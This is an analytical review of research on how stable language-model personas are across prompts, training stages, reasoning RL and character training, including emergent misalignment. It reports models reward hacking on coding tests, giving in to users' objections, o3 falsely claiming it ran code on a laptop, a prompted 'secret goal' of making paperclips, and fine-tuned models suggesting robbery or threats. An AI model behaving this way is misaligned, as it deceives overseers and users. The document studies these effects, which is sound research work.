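Models told to be a Buddhist monk answered more consistently than the default assistant, while those given a profile based on schizophrenia answered less consistently. The assistant is therefore not the most consistent character these models can play, at least on a questionnaire. The monk result may only reflect that questions about staying calm have more obvious answers for that character.

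In another test, Tosato and colleagues reworded the questions and compared answers given with and without the earlier questions in the context. Including the conversation history made answers more variable in the 19 models with under 50 billion parameters and less variable in the four larger ones. We'd expect the second result if a large model treats its earlier answers as evidence about who is answering. But there are only four large models, all from the Llama and Qwen families. Their reported p-value is below 0.001, although the test used can't give one below 0.125 with four data points. The calculation must have used something else as data points, probably individual questions, so the p-value is little evidence about other large models.

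Letting models reason before they answered mostly made their answers more variable. By contrast, *PTCBENCH* (2026) reports very little variation when models took a personality test five times under neutral conditions. The two results are compatible because a model can answer consistently when the context stays the same and still answer differently when the context changes.

### Do larger models drift more?

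In *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a model discuss 36 personal topics, such as regrets and friendship, without assigning either copy a persona. After 12, 24 and 36 topics, they gave the model 14 questionnaires, which produced 40 scores in total. They counted a score as steady if statistical tests found no significant change.

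Of the 40 scores, 23 stayed steady in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 6 in the 70B version and 7 in the 405B version. The number of steady scores fell less with model size in the other open families, from 27 to 19 in Mixtral and from 20 to 16 in Qwen 2. Choi and colleagues conclude that larger models drift more.

This way of counting makes noisy models look more stable. Suppose a score changes by an average of 0.2 points over 20 conversations. If the standard deviation of the change across conversations is 0.6, the average change is about 1.5 times its standard error, which isn't significant. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the same change is about 3 times its standard error, which is significant. Larger models tend to answer more consistently, so they could show significant changes more often without drifting any further.

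The conversations provide better evidence of a difference between small and large models. Small models often declined to discuss personal topics on the grounds that they were AIs, which kept them closer to the assistant persona. Larger models went along with a conversation that seemed to call for two people with pasts, and invented details about their lives. Those details stayed in the context and could affect later answers.

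This pattern may not hold in newer models. When Luz de Araujo and colleagues interviewed newer models without assigning them a persona, the models apparently kept describing themselves as AIs. Larger models in that study also kept assigned characters somewhat better, while the largest model that Bigelow and colleagues tested needed only a few examples to adopt a new character. All of these results could be explained if larger models are better at continuing whatever character the context establishes, so that how easily their persona changes depends on the conversation.

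### What models say and what they do

Most of this evidence comes from asking models about themselves. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether such answers predict behaviour. They first compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions, using three system prompts, three temperatures and three runs of each combination. Post-training reduced the variability of the Big Five scores by 40% and of a self-regulation score by 45%. The tuned models also described themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic.

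Twelve post-trained models then completed tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. In people, some personality traits predict behaviour on tasks like these. In the models, only about 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction expected from people, compared with 50% by chance. Prompting a model to be agreeable greatly raised its self-reported agreeableness but had almost no effect on how often it gave in to a user's opinion.

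Han and colleagues conclude that post-training makes what models say about themselves more stable but doesn't make their behaviour consistent. The first claim is well supported, but they didn't give the behavioural tasks to the base models, so the study can't show whether post-training also made behaviour more consistent.

A model can also behave steadily without showing human-like associations. For example, an assistant could be consistently kind and consistently refuse to change a correct answer, which is what developers usually want. In addition, if post-training makes a model describe itself in nearly the same way every time, those descriptions vary too little to predict much.

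Studies that track both self-descriptions and observers' ratings over time give better evidence of a gap. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models with assigned personas described themselves almost the same way at turn 18 as at turn 6 (average changes were 0.20 points or less). Over the same turns, observers' ratings of strongly expressed personas fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on how the prompt described the persona. The default assistant persona may not fade in the same way as these assigned ones.

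### Checkpoints after each stage

Comparing a base model with a finished chat model shows only the combined effect of several kinds of training. Weights for OLMo and Tülu are available after supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, so researchers can measure a trait after each stage. In Nguyen's coin-flip test, preferences for harmless tasks appeared during preference optimisation, but other traits follow different patterns.

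*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The tests used 1,000 factual questions that every model answered correctly at first, and 11 objections of varying force. In OLMo 3 7B, the rate was 12% after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after preference optimisation, then remained stable through reasoning RL. In Tülu 3 8B, preference optimisation slightly reduced the rate.

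The difference seems to come mostly from the data. In about half of OLMo's preference pairs, the preferred answer came from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen 3 0.6B. The larger Qwen model gives in to users 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Blank and colleagues found that training on these pairs alone raised the rate of giving in to 35%, while swapping the preferred and rejected answers lowered it to 0.6%. None of the examples they checked showed a model giving in to an objection.

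The KL formula helps to explain how this can happen. If one model C wrote every preferred answer and another model R every rejected one, the reward that best explains the choices is log[p_C(y)/p_R(y)]. The optimum is then proportional to

π₀(y) · [p_C(y) / p_R(y)]^(1/β)

Anything C does more often than R becomes more likely, including behaviour that no example shows. Training on pairs can therefore change a character in ways its developers didn't intend and couldn't find by reading the data.

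Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, found that supervised fine-tuning has the most influence on the political positions Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models take on topics such as immigration. Fine-tuning Llama 3 3B on conversations with an earlier chatbot raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and most of the change came in the first tenth of training. On a different dataset, the probability of a neutral answer rose by only 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15. Perez and colleagues had found that models expressed stronger political views with more RLHF, so post-training can make a model more neutral or less.

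Bhatia and colleagues describe the later effect of preference training as minimal. They attribute this to common datasets, in which the preferred and rejected answers express similar values. Their results are less clear-cut, since one preference-training method raised support for climate action by 0.27, not much less than the largest effect of fine-tuning on immigration. When they built answer pairs that differed more in values, preference training changed the models' positions more.

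*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) studied how OLMo 3 7B responds to 1,652 requests for personal advice. A judge model classed 26.9% of the base model's replies as reassuring, compared with 70.2% after supervised fine-tuning, 78.2% after preference optimisation and 74.0% in the final model. Two other judges also found a rise but classed only about 40% of the final model's replies as reassuring. Kumar and colleagues use "persona" to mean the approach of a single reply, so the rise is mostly a change of register.

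Their study also tests how much of the model's ability to challenge people remains after training. They took 77 situations in which a human adviser had challenged the person asking, and sampled the final model repeatedly on each. At least one constructive challenge appeared in 7.9% of the situations with six samples, and in 20.8% with 64. If the chance were the same in every situation, the first figure would imply about 58% with 64 samples. The model must therefore challenge people fairly readily in a few situations and almost never in the rest. When the prompt specified the approach to take, the figure for 64 samples rose to 45.5%, so the model could still produce challenges that it rarely gave by default.

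*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* comes closer to measuring how firmly each stage fixes a trait, because it tests how far steering can move the trait. For three of the four traits in OLMo 3 7B, steering had a 37% to 53% smaller effect after preference optimisation than after supervised fine-tuning. For the fourth, steering had almost no effect after fine-tuning but a clear effect after preference optimisation, so even by this measure, the stages don't all make the persona firmer.

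### Which trends survive

Traits do not change in a consistent direction with more RLHF steps or across stages of training. The direction depends on the trait and, for a given trait, on the data. The clearest effect of post-training as a whole is that models answer questions about themselves more consistently than base models do.

Two trends with model size are better supported. Larger models often agree more with users, as Perez and colleagues found in 2022 and Blank and colleagues found again in newer models. Among post-trained models, larger ones also answer personality tests more consistently, although ceiling effects may explain part of this. There is much weaker evidence that larger models drift further from their default persona, since it comes mainly from 2024 models and a method that penalises consistency.

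Differences between model families also make size comparisons harder to interpret. In *Stick to your Role!* (2024), Mixtral, Mistral, Qwen and GPT-3.5 models expressed the values of simulated people more stably than Llama 2 and Phi models did. A study that took its small models from one group and its large models from the other could find a false size trend or miss a real one. Families also differ in their post-training data and chat templates, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed the sizes of the GPT models that Choi and colleagues tested. Mixtral uses only some of its parameters for each token, so its total size isn't directly comparable with Llama's.

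Public checkpoints avoid many of these problems, but each stage starts from the model that the previous stage produced. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) points out that comparing checkpoints from a single sequence can't separate a stage's own effect from what it inherits from earlier stages, so it compares five training paths, including two that apply preference optimisation and reinforcement learning in opposite orders.

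Researchers could measure concentration directly by taking checkpoints of one model family at several sizes and repeating the experiments that add examples to the context. The fitted curves would help show whether a training stage lowers the other character's prior or makes the model less responsive to each example.

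## Comparisons of models with and without reasoning reinforcement learning

Reasoning RL rewards correct answers in any voice. It could still push a model towards one problem-solving manner and away from the characters it learned in pre-training, because answers in some voices are correct more often. The available comparisons show at most a small narrowing of this kind. In the best-controlled comparison, supervised fine-tuning on the same problems narrowed the model more than reasoning RL did.

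### How much persona prompts change accuracy

Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, measured how far a persona prompt changes a model's accuracy. They gave twelve public chat models the 500 mathematics problems of the MATH500 benchmark under 16 different system prompts. Some prompts assigned a role, such as physics professor, carpenter or kindergartener, and others a trait, such as clever or dumb. The persona stability score is

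S = (lowest accuracy under any persona prompt) / (highest accuracy under any persona prompt)

A model scores 0.6 if it solves 30% of the problems under its worst prompt and 50% under its best. A score of 1 means the prompt made no difference to accuracy.

| Family | Stability on MATH500, smallest to largest model | Reasoning RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (0.6B to 32B) | 0.88, 0.97, 0.97, 0.96, 0.97 | 32B model only |
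| Gemma 3 (1B to 27B) | 0.50, 0.70, 0.87, 0.92 | Mixed with other rewards |
| Llama 3 (1B to 70B) | 0.50, 0.71, 0.93 | None |

Oh and colleagues suggest that reasoning RL may explain Qwen's lead, but the four smaller Qwen models didn't go through it. Their developers distilled them instead, training them to imitate larger Qwen3 models, and the distilled 4B model is as stable as the 32B one. The smaller models' stability may come from imitating models that had been through reasoning RL, or from something else that Qwen models share, such as their pre-training data.

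Larger and more accurate models also tend to score higher. This doesn't explain the whole gap, since Qwen3 0.6B and Llama 3.1 8B both solved roughly 45% of the problems under most prompts, but Qwen scored 0.88 and Llama 0.71. So the families probably differ, but we can't tell why from this comparison.

The score also falls below 1 by chance, because it compares the extremes of 16 noisy measurements. On AIME 2024, a much harder set of problems, Qwen3 32B solved about 25% of the problems, and its accuracy typically varied by about 5 percentage points between runs. With that much variation and five runs per prompt, a model that ignored the prompts would score around 0.73. Qwen3 32B scored 0.67, so most of its apparent sensitivity to personas could be noise.

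### Training as a filter on styles

To explain how a reward for correct answers could affect a model's manner, Oh and colleagues treat each answer as having a style s and a chain of reasoning. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. With the usual KL penalty, the best solution gives each style a probability proportional to

π₀(s | x) · [1 + (e^(1/β) − 1) · μ(s, x)]

where π₀ is the reference model, x is the problem, and μ(s, x) is the reference model's chance of solving x when it writes in style s. This is the formula for how RLHF reweights personas, applied to a reward with only two values.

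The effect of training on character therefore depends on how often each character solves the problem. If a pirate and a professor solve it equally often, training leaves the odds between them unchanged. If the professor solves it 90% of the time and the pirate 10%, then with β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds in the professor's favour by about 9, or 2.2 nats. In the earlier RLHF example, the same β and a one-point difference in reward multiplied the odds by 22,000. The effect is much smaller here because the pirate sometimes earns the reward too, and training makes his correct answers more likely. Training can reduce a style's relative odds without limit only if that style never solves the problem.

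In theory, reasoning RL does little to remove a character who is competent at mathematics. A real training run could still go past the theoretical optimum, or carry a style from mathematics into other conversations. Oh et al. acknowledge that style and reasoning are harder to separate in real models than in their formula.

Another of their results shows why the stability score can be misleading. If a model gets a persona prompt with each training problem, and its accuracy under prompt p starts at μ_p, its accuracy at the optimum is

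e^(1/β) · μ_p / (e^(1/β) · μ_p + 1 − μ_p)

Training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same amount under every prompt. If it multiplies them by 10, accuracies of 30% and 50% become 81% and 91%, and the stability score rises from 0.60 to 0.89. But the odds under the worse prompt are still 0.43 times the odds under the better one, so the persona prompt affects the log-odds exactly as much as it did before training. The score rises only because both accuracies are closer to 100%.

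### Different training from the same checkpoint

Comparing versions of one model avoids most of the differences between model families. Oh and colleagues started each version from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained it on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and tested it on MATH500 and on PersonaGym, a role-playing benchmark. PersonaGym's consistency score measures whether the model keeps an assigned identity when asked about it.

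| Version | Worst accuracy | Best accuracy | Stability | Role-play consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.6% | 46.0% | 0.619 | 3.19 |
| Reasoning RL | 34.0% | 49.6% | 0.675 | 3.06 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 30.3% | 37.2% | 0.805 | 2.53 |
| Distillation from Llama 3.1 70B | 35.6% | 48.0% | 0.720 | 2.72 |
| Distillation from Qwen3 32B | 37.6% | 48.2% | 0.764 | 3.12 |
| Reasoning RL with persona prompts | 41.0% | 48.6% | 0.818 | 3.41 |

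Supervised fine-tuning raised stability more than three times as much as reasoning RL did, and lowered role-play consistency about five times as much. This considerably weakens the claim that reasoning RL is what narrows personas. Part of the rise in stability came from the fine-tuned model getting worse under its best prompt, but the result is similar in log-odds, which are less affected by this. The gap between the best and worst prompts was 0.75 nats at the start, 0.65 after reasoning RL and 0.31 after supervised fine-tuning. Imitating Llama 3.1 70B, which had no reasoning RL, also raised stability more than reasoning RL did.

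The effect of reasoning RL is also small compared with the uncertainty in the measurements. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 0.715 in the comparison of model families but 0.619 as the starting model in this one, possibly because the test settings differed. That difference is larger than the gain from reasoning RL. On easy coding problems, reasoning RL lowered stability from 0.741 to 0.721.

The fall in role-play consistency may be very small too. PersonaGym's published scores all match multiples of 1/32, as we'd expect if two judges each gave one whole-number rating to each of 16 personas. If so, the fall from 3.19 to 3.06 is a net loss of four points over 32 ratings. The model's average over PersonaGym's five tasks barely changed. If reasoning RL narrowed anything, it was probably the model's register, because it made the model worse at using a character's habits of speech (2.44 to 2.13) but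 better at choosing the actions the character would take (2.69 to 2.84).

The last row of the table shows PerMix-RLVR, the method Oh and colleagues propose. It adds a randomly chosen persona prompt to each training problem and still rewards only correct answers. The resulting model was more stable than the starting model and better at keeping an assigned identity. A reward for correct answers alone therefore doesn't have to suppress other characters, at least if training includes them.

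All these versions started from a chat model and were trained briefly on fairly easy problems, so the results may not hold for large-scale reasoning RL. A little evidence comes from the fuller training of OLMo 3 7B. Blank and colleagues found that the model's tendency to give in to objections stayed the same through the reasoning RL stage.

### Right answers in a child's voice

A model can keep the same accuracy while its character changes completely. Suppose a system prompt tells two models that they are kindergarteners. Both might solve an equation correctly, but one might explain the solution with sweets while the other ignores the prompt and writes like a textbook. Both would get a high stability score because their answers are correct. A model that played the child most faithfully would get the equation wrong and score lower.

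Oh and colleagues tried to measure manner separately by having a judge model pick which of two answers sounded more like a kindergartener. The judge picked Llama 3.1 8B in 50% of pairs and Qwen3 32B in 33%, and rated the rest as ties. But Qwen solved over 80% of the problems and Llama fewer than half, so the judge may have picked Llama more often because its answers contained more mistakes.

Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues (2026), in *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus*, tested voice and ability separately in three newer reasoning models. They used 1,568 multiple-choice exam questions, from elementary school to A-level, and six roles from kindergartener to university teacher. A judge scored from 0 to 2 how well the model's written reasoning fitted the voice of its role. The researchers also measured accuracy on questions that should have been too hard for the role:

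| Prompt | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen3.5 4B | OLMo 3 7B Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role only | 84% | 90% | 81% |
| Role, with an instruction to answer "idk" when a question is too hard | 37% | 43% | 80% |
| Role, with guidelines and the start of the reply written for the model | 50% | 53% | 25% |

When the prompt gave only a role, all three models kept nearly all of their ability. Gemma and Qwen showed less of their ability when the prompt set explicit limits, while OLMo hardly changed under any ordinary prompt. OLMo's average score for voice was 1.22 with only a role, but its scores varied widely between roles. We'd expect this from a model that always writes like a competent adult, a voice that would suit the university teacher but not the child.

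OLMo could still play a weaker student when reminded of its role. Sarapat and colleagues noticed that it rarely mentioned the role while reasoning, so they started its reply with a reminder. Its accuracy on the too-hard questions then fell to 25%, but it also fell from 88% to 51% on questions the role should have been able to answer. Guidance in the model's own turn had far more effect than similar guidance in the system prompt, much as planted answers did in the experiments with examples.

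Sarapat and colleagues didn't test matching models without reasoning RL, so we can't attribute OLMo's behaviour to that training. An assistant also has good reason to answer an exam question correctly whatever role it is playing. Still, the study shows that accuracy can stay stable both in a model that adopts a character's voice and in one that mostly ignores the character.

### Whose voice the chain of thought is in

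A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer, which could be in the assistant's voice even when the answer is not. Marks and colleagues think it is unclear whether models treat the chain of thought as the assistant's thinking or as a calculation that helps them predict what the assistant will say. If they treat it as the assistant's thinking, the assistant persona would shape the reasoning as well as the answer, and Marks and colleagues would expect the reasoning to stay readable.

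*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) provides some direct evidence from OpenAI's o3-mini. The model's chain of thought often referred to its role as ChatGPT, but after reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers, it sometimes named other personas. So training can change which character appears in the reasoning. However, a reference to ChatGPT doesn't necessarily mean that the assistant is speaking, because the model could be mentioning ChatGPT the way an author planning a scene mentions a character.

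The opening words of a chain of thought can also lead a model to take on another character. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with an unfinished sentence about not revealing its "secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips", a goal familiar from stories about dangerous AI. It then wrote a normal, helpful answer. They consider it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal, so the model was probably drawing on fictional AIs in its pre-training data.

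A model's answer doesn't always follow from its reasoning. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its reasoning that this was correct, began its answer with "No", and then corrected itself. A chain of thought that sounds like the assistant is therefore imperfect evidence of what the model will say next.

Reasoning might still help keep a model in the assistant persona, for instance if the model wrote that it is an AI before answering a question about its past. But if the model samples its reasoning from the same mixture of characters as its answers, the reasoning won't, on average, change the odds that it answers as the assistant, just as its replies don't. Reasoning would help only if training had made it more reliably assistant-like than the answers.

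Experiments don't show that reasoning consistently stabilises a model's persona. Tosato and colleagues found that reasoning mostly made questionnaire answers more variable. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, conclude that reasoning reduces the risk of harmful answers when a model is assigned a persona, but doesn't remove it.

### When the reward teaches cheating

In reward hacking, a model earns the reward from an automatic check without doing the task, for instance by making a program's tests pass without fixing the program. Such cheating may be evidence about what kind of character the assistant is, as insecure code was in Betley and colleagues' experiment.

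In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested whether reward hacking displaces a character that earlier training had taught. They trained versions of gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, to follow a short constitution. It included rules to be honest and never game an evaluation, and two preferences that were easy to track, for certain cheeses and for America. They then trained these versions and the original model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that allowed cheating.

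Cheating was measured on coding problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. On one set, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% during training. The versions with a constitution also learned to cheat. Using about a quarter of the training to reward them for following the constitution didn't reduce their cheating on code.

The effect was smaller outside coding. In one test, the model is asked for short pieces of writing and shown a scoring rule it could exploit, such as one that counts words like "grateful" in a thank-you note. After the same training, the versions with a constitution exploited these rules about half as often as the original model. The rate of harmful actions in simulated agent tasks rose slightly, and severe misalignment in unrelated conversations stayed near zero.

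We'd expect cheating to spread further if the training had made the assistant generally dishonest. It looks more like the model learned a habit of cheating on coding tasks and kept most of its character elsewhere. But these results come from only one model, gpt-oss-20b, and Khursheed and colleagues trained each constitution into it only once.

Some changes may have been unrelated to cheating. The preference for America often weakened even when the later training didn't reward breaking any rule, though the preference for cheeses mostly survived. One version lied more after training on the hackable tasks, but it also lied more after training on ordinary bug-fixing tasks. More reinforcement learning can therefore weaken part of a trained character even if the reward is harmless.

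Other experiments found broader effects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports some misaligned behaviour in GPT-4o after supervised fine-tuning on 6,000 coding answers that cheated on tests. The paper also identifies a "toxic persona" feature in misaligned versions of GPT-4o. Marks and colleagues note that this feature responds to quotes from morally questionable characters in pre-training text, and that amplifying or suppressing it does the same to the misalignment. Training on bad behaviour can apparently bring out a character the model had already learned in pre-training.

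If the misalignment comes from what cheating implies about the assistant, presenting cheating as acceptable should prevent it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an experiment with about 56,000 synthetic documents that portray reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The reinforcement learning used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which a model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by copying the expected outputs into its code. According to Khursheed and colleagues' summary, the documents didn't prevent wider misalignment once the model had learned to cheat.

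This does not fit easily with the persona selection model, which explains why an explicit request for insecure code prevented misalignment in earlier experiments. One possible explanation is that a request in the prompt directly changes what each training example means, whereas the documents work only if the model applies a general belief to its own behaviour.

### More reinforcement learning

Developers now do much more post-training than they did when most of the models in these comparisons came out. Marks and colleagues expect that a very large increase could make persona-based accounts less useful. Reinforcement learning alone can train networks from random weights to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. Their skill can't come from a character learned in pre-training, and with enough post-training, a chat model might also acquire goal-directed behaviour that doesn't belong to any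 persona.

They think this could become more likely if developers train models on tasks for which human characters are a poor guide, such as running hundreds of factories at once or interpreting data from industrial sensors. But the growing amount of text about chatbots in pre-training data may give later models a more detailed assistant character for post-training to reuse.

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues said they hadn't noticed the persona selection model becoming a worse guide during 2025, although post-training had grown substantially that year. They describe this as an intuitive judgement, which is weaker evidence than a test. Human characters still show up in at least one reasoning model, OpenAI's o3, which has sometimes claimed that it ran code on its own MacBook Pro and blamed an error on miscopying a number from the screen.

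Even if persona accounts became less useful, the assistant persona wouldn't necessarily become easier to displace, because more training could also build a mechanism that keeps it in place.

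## Training experiments that strengthen or displace the persona

Character training can give a model a new default character that persists even when a user tells it to stop role-playing. But further training can displace a default character with little data. In some models, training on a few thousand examples of bad code or bad advice leads to hostile answers on unrelated subjects, and training on fewer than 150 good examples can reverse most of the change.

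### Character training step by step

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) describe a complete method for character training, and they released its code and data. They trained three small chat models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) to adopt each of 11 personas. Most of the personas, such as the sarcastic, poetic and nonchalant ones, differ from an ordinary assistant in manner. Three differ more in values: one loves all living beings, one puts the flourishing of humanity first, and one gives harmful advice while seeming helpful.

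The method has three steps:

1. The researchers write a constitution of about ten statements in the first person. For the humorous persona, one of these is about enjoying playful banter.
2. GLM 4.5 Air, a larger model, answers a set of prompts with the constitution in its system prompt. The model in training answers the same prompts without the constitution. Direct preference optimisation then trains it to favour GLM's answers over its own.
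3. The model writes about itself. It answers ten prompts 1,000 times each, including a request for a Wikipedia-style biography, and holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers then fine-tune it on these 12,000 transcripts.

The third step adds details that the constitution leaves out. For instance, the Llama model trained to be nonchalant wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

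As with OLMo's preference pairs, the second step may also teach the smaller model GLM habits unrelated to the constitution.

### What the trained models prefer

Maiya and colleagues measured the models' preferences through their choices. A system prompt named two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told the model to adopt one without saying which. A judge model then read the answer and decided which trait the model had chosen. From 25,000 answers, they calculated an Elo rating for each trait, as in chess. If traits A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the model should choose A with probability

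1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 200 points means that the model chooses A about 76% of the time.

Character training spread out the trait ratings, so the models' preferences became stronger. It also lowered the ratings of opposing traits, such as arrogance in the loving persona, although the constitutions describe only the desired behaviour. The three models also became more alike. The average rank correlation between their ratings rose from 0.44 to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. Some of this similarity may come from GLM, which was the teacher model for all three and judged their answers.

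### Whether the new character holds

Maiya and colleagues tested how well models kept their new personas when told to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. They checked whether a classifier could identify the intended persona from each answer. Models given a persona only through a system prompt often reverted to a generic assistant. Activation steering held up better in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen, and it sometimes produced exaggerated or incoherent answers. On average, the character-trained models kept their personas best.

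This is good evidence that training changed the models' default character, but weaker evidence that the context can't shift it. A model trained to be sarcastic can follow the instruction and stay sarcastic, because that is now its ordinary manner, while a model that is sarcastic only because of a system prompt has to stop being sarcastic. Asking both to play an earnest schoolteacher would be a stronger test of whether context can shift the trained character.

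In a second test, the original chat model wrote the first answer in a conversation, and a trained version then responded to "Tell me more". The first answer is evidence for the old assistant persona, so a model that weighs context heavily should return to that persona. The table gives the classifier's F1 score for identifying the new persona in the second answer, where 1 is perfect.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
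|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Preference training and self-written data | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The self-written data therefore made the characters considerably more robust to one contrary turn, though dozens might still overcome them. The classifier probably relies mostly on the manner of the writing, so these scores are weak evidence of whether the models' values are equally robust.

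### What Anthropic hopes to achieve

Anthropic also wants Claude to have a stable character. In its January 2026 constitution, the company says it cares about Claude's "psychological security, sense of self, and well-being", partly because these may affect Claude's judgement and safety (Fortune, 2026). Axios's *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) describes the company as betting that training models to reason about values and judgement, as well as to follow guardrails, will be safer and more durable than racing to release them. These are statements of intent, so they aren't evidence that Claude's character is stable.

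In an assessment of its own models, Anthropic also reported on its alignment blog that training Claude on documents about its constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably improved its scores on alignment tests very different from the training material. The company found that training on examples of good behaviour was often not enough by itself, and that explaining why some actions are better than others worked well.

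Outside researchers have found that this kind of training can be fragile. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained the base version of GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for choosing which trading ship to send on a voyage. After general instruction training, they fine-tuned the model on 8,192 choices in which the charter and profit maximisation favoured the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

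They then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples replaced by ones that favoured profit over the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. It still discussed and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking it about its principles would not have revealed the change.

Those 164 examples were only 2% of the fine-tuning data, but they were the only ones that distinguished between the two motives, so their large effect is less surprising. The experiment also used a narrow task and a simplified version of post-training, and Baines and colleagues caution that AI companies' methods may differ. But there was a similar gap in *Shallow Beliefs*, where the documents that failed to prevent misalignment did lead models to describe reward hacking favourably.

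### Training against drift

Activation capping, from *The Assistant Axis*, limits drift as the model writes but doesn't change its weights. Some researchers have instead trained models to stay in character throughout a conversation, mostly using assigned characters.

*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method in which a judge scores each message from 0 to 1 for consistency with the persona or with earlier messages. Reinforcement learning then rewards consistency over the whole conversation. In the paper's experiments, this method produced significantly less inconsistency than supervised fine-tuning or prompting.

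*Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) proposes a penalty on the model's internal state at every turn:

loss = −log [exp(s(r)) / Σ exp(s(r′))]

Here r is the answer the persona should give, the sum covers all the available answers, and s measures how closely the model's state matches an answer's embedding. The loss is small when the state is much closer to the right answer than to the others. Training with this loss requires knowing the right answer at each turn, which would be hard for an assistant in open-ended conversation.

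In *Point of Order* (2025), fine-tuning made the speakers in simulated civic meetings more stable. How recognisable each speaker was changed by an average of 0.080 between early and late turns, compared with 0.128 without fine-tuning, and the change was smaller in 12 of 18 comparisons. The fine-tuned speakers often became more recognisable as the meeting went on, perhaps because the growing transcript looked more like the training data. If so, the benefit might disappear in a conversation that looked nothing like a meeting.

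There is better evidence that trained traits can carry over to new subjects. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with health conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and caution. The resulting model did better on 17 of 19 tests outside health, including tests of deception and reward hacking, than a model that had the same amount of ordinary training.

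In a separate experiment with conversations from many domains, rewarding general helpfulness instead of these traits produced no significant improvement on a representative set of tests. The choice of reward therefore seems to matter more than the topic of the conversations. The model trained on many domains also became somewhat more cautious, refusing 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5% for the comparison model. Neither experiment tested whether the traits last through a long conversation.

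### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a broad change in a model's character after fine-tuning on narrow examples of bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code.

Schreiber and Goldstein note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected after seeing interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. The change was therefore broad, but most answers weren't misaligned.

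Wang and colleagues, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a version of GPT-4o trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank. In datasets of 6,000 examples, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure.

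Good training examples can offset bad ones if they are evidence that the assistant is still helpful. This may explain why only one of six models in *Activation Oracles* (2025) became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18%, after fine-tuning on data that was half ordinary chat and half bad advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports.

Models also differ greatly in how easily training changes them. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a version trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both training runs. When asked to complete a sentence about being betrayed, the DeepSeek version trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the one trained on insecure code wrote about threatening the person with a gun.

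However, Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which smaller models, with as few as 14 billion parameters, gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. The size threshold for misalignment may therefore depend on the training data and method.

Misalignment usually appeared late in training. In one run, DeepSeek had learned 93% of the coding task after 8 of 40 steps without becoming significantly misaligned. This doesn't fit well with the idea that each insecure answer is evidence of a malicious assistant, since we'd then expect the character to change as the model learned the task. But the change may have started earlier and been too small to detect.

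### Persona features and re-alignment

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to look for what had changed inside GPT-4o. They ranked the features by how much more active they became after harmful fine-tuning, then amplified or suppressed the top 1,000 to see which controlled misalignment. The "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect, and several others were associated with sarcastic characters.

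The toxic persona feature became more active even when only 5% of the training data was bad and the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. The persona may therefore start to change before the change is visible in the model's answers.

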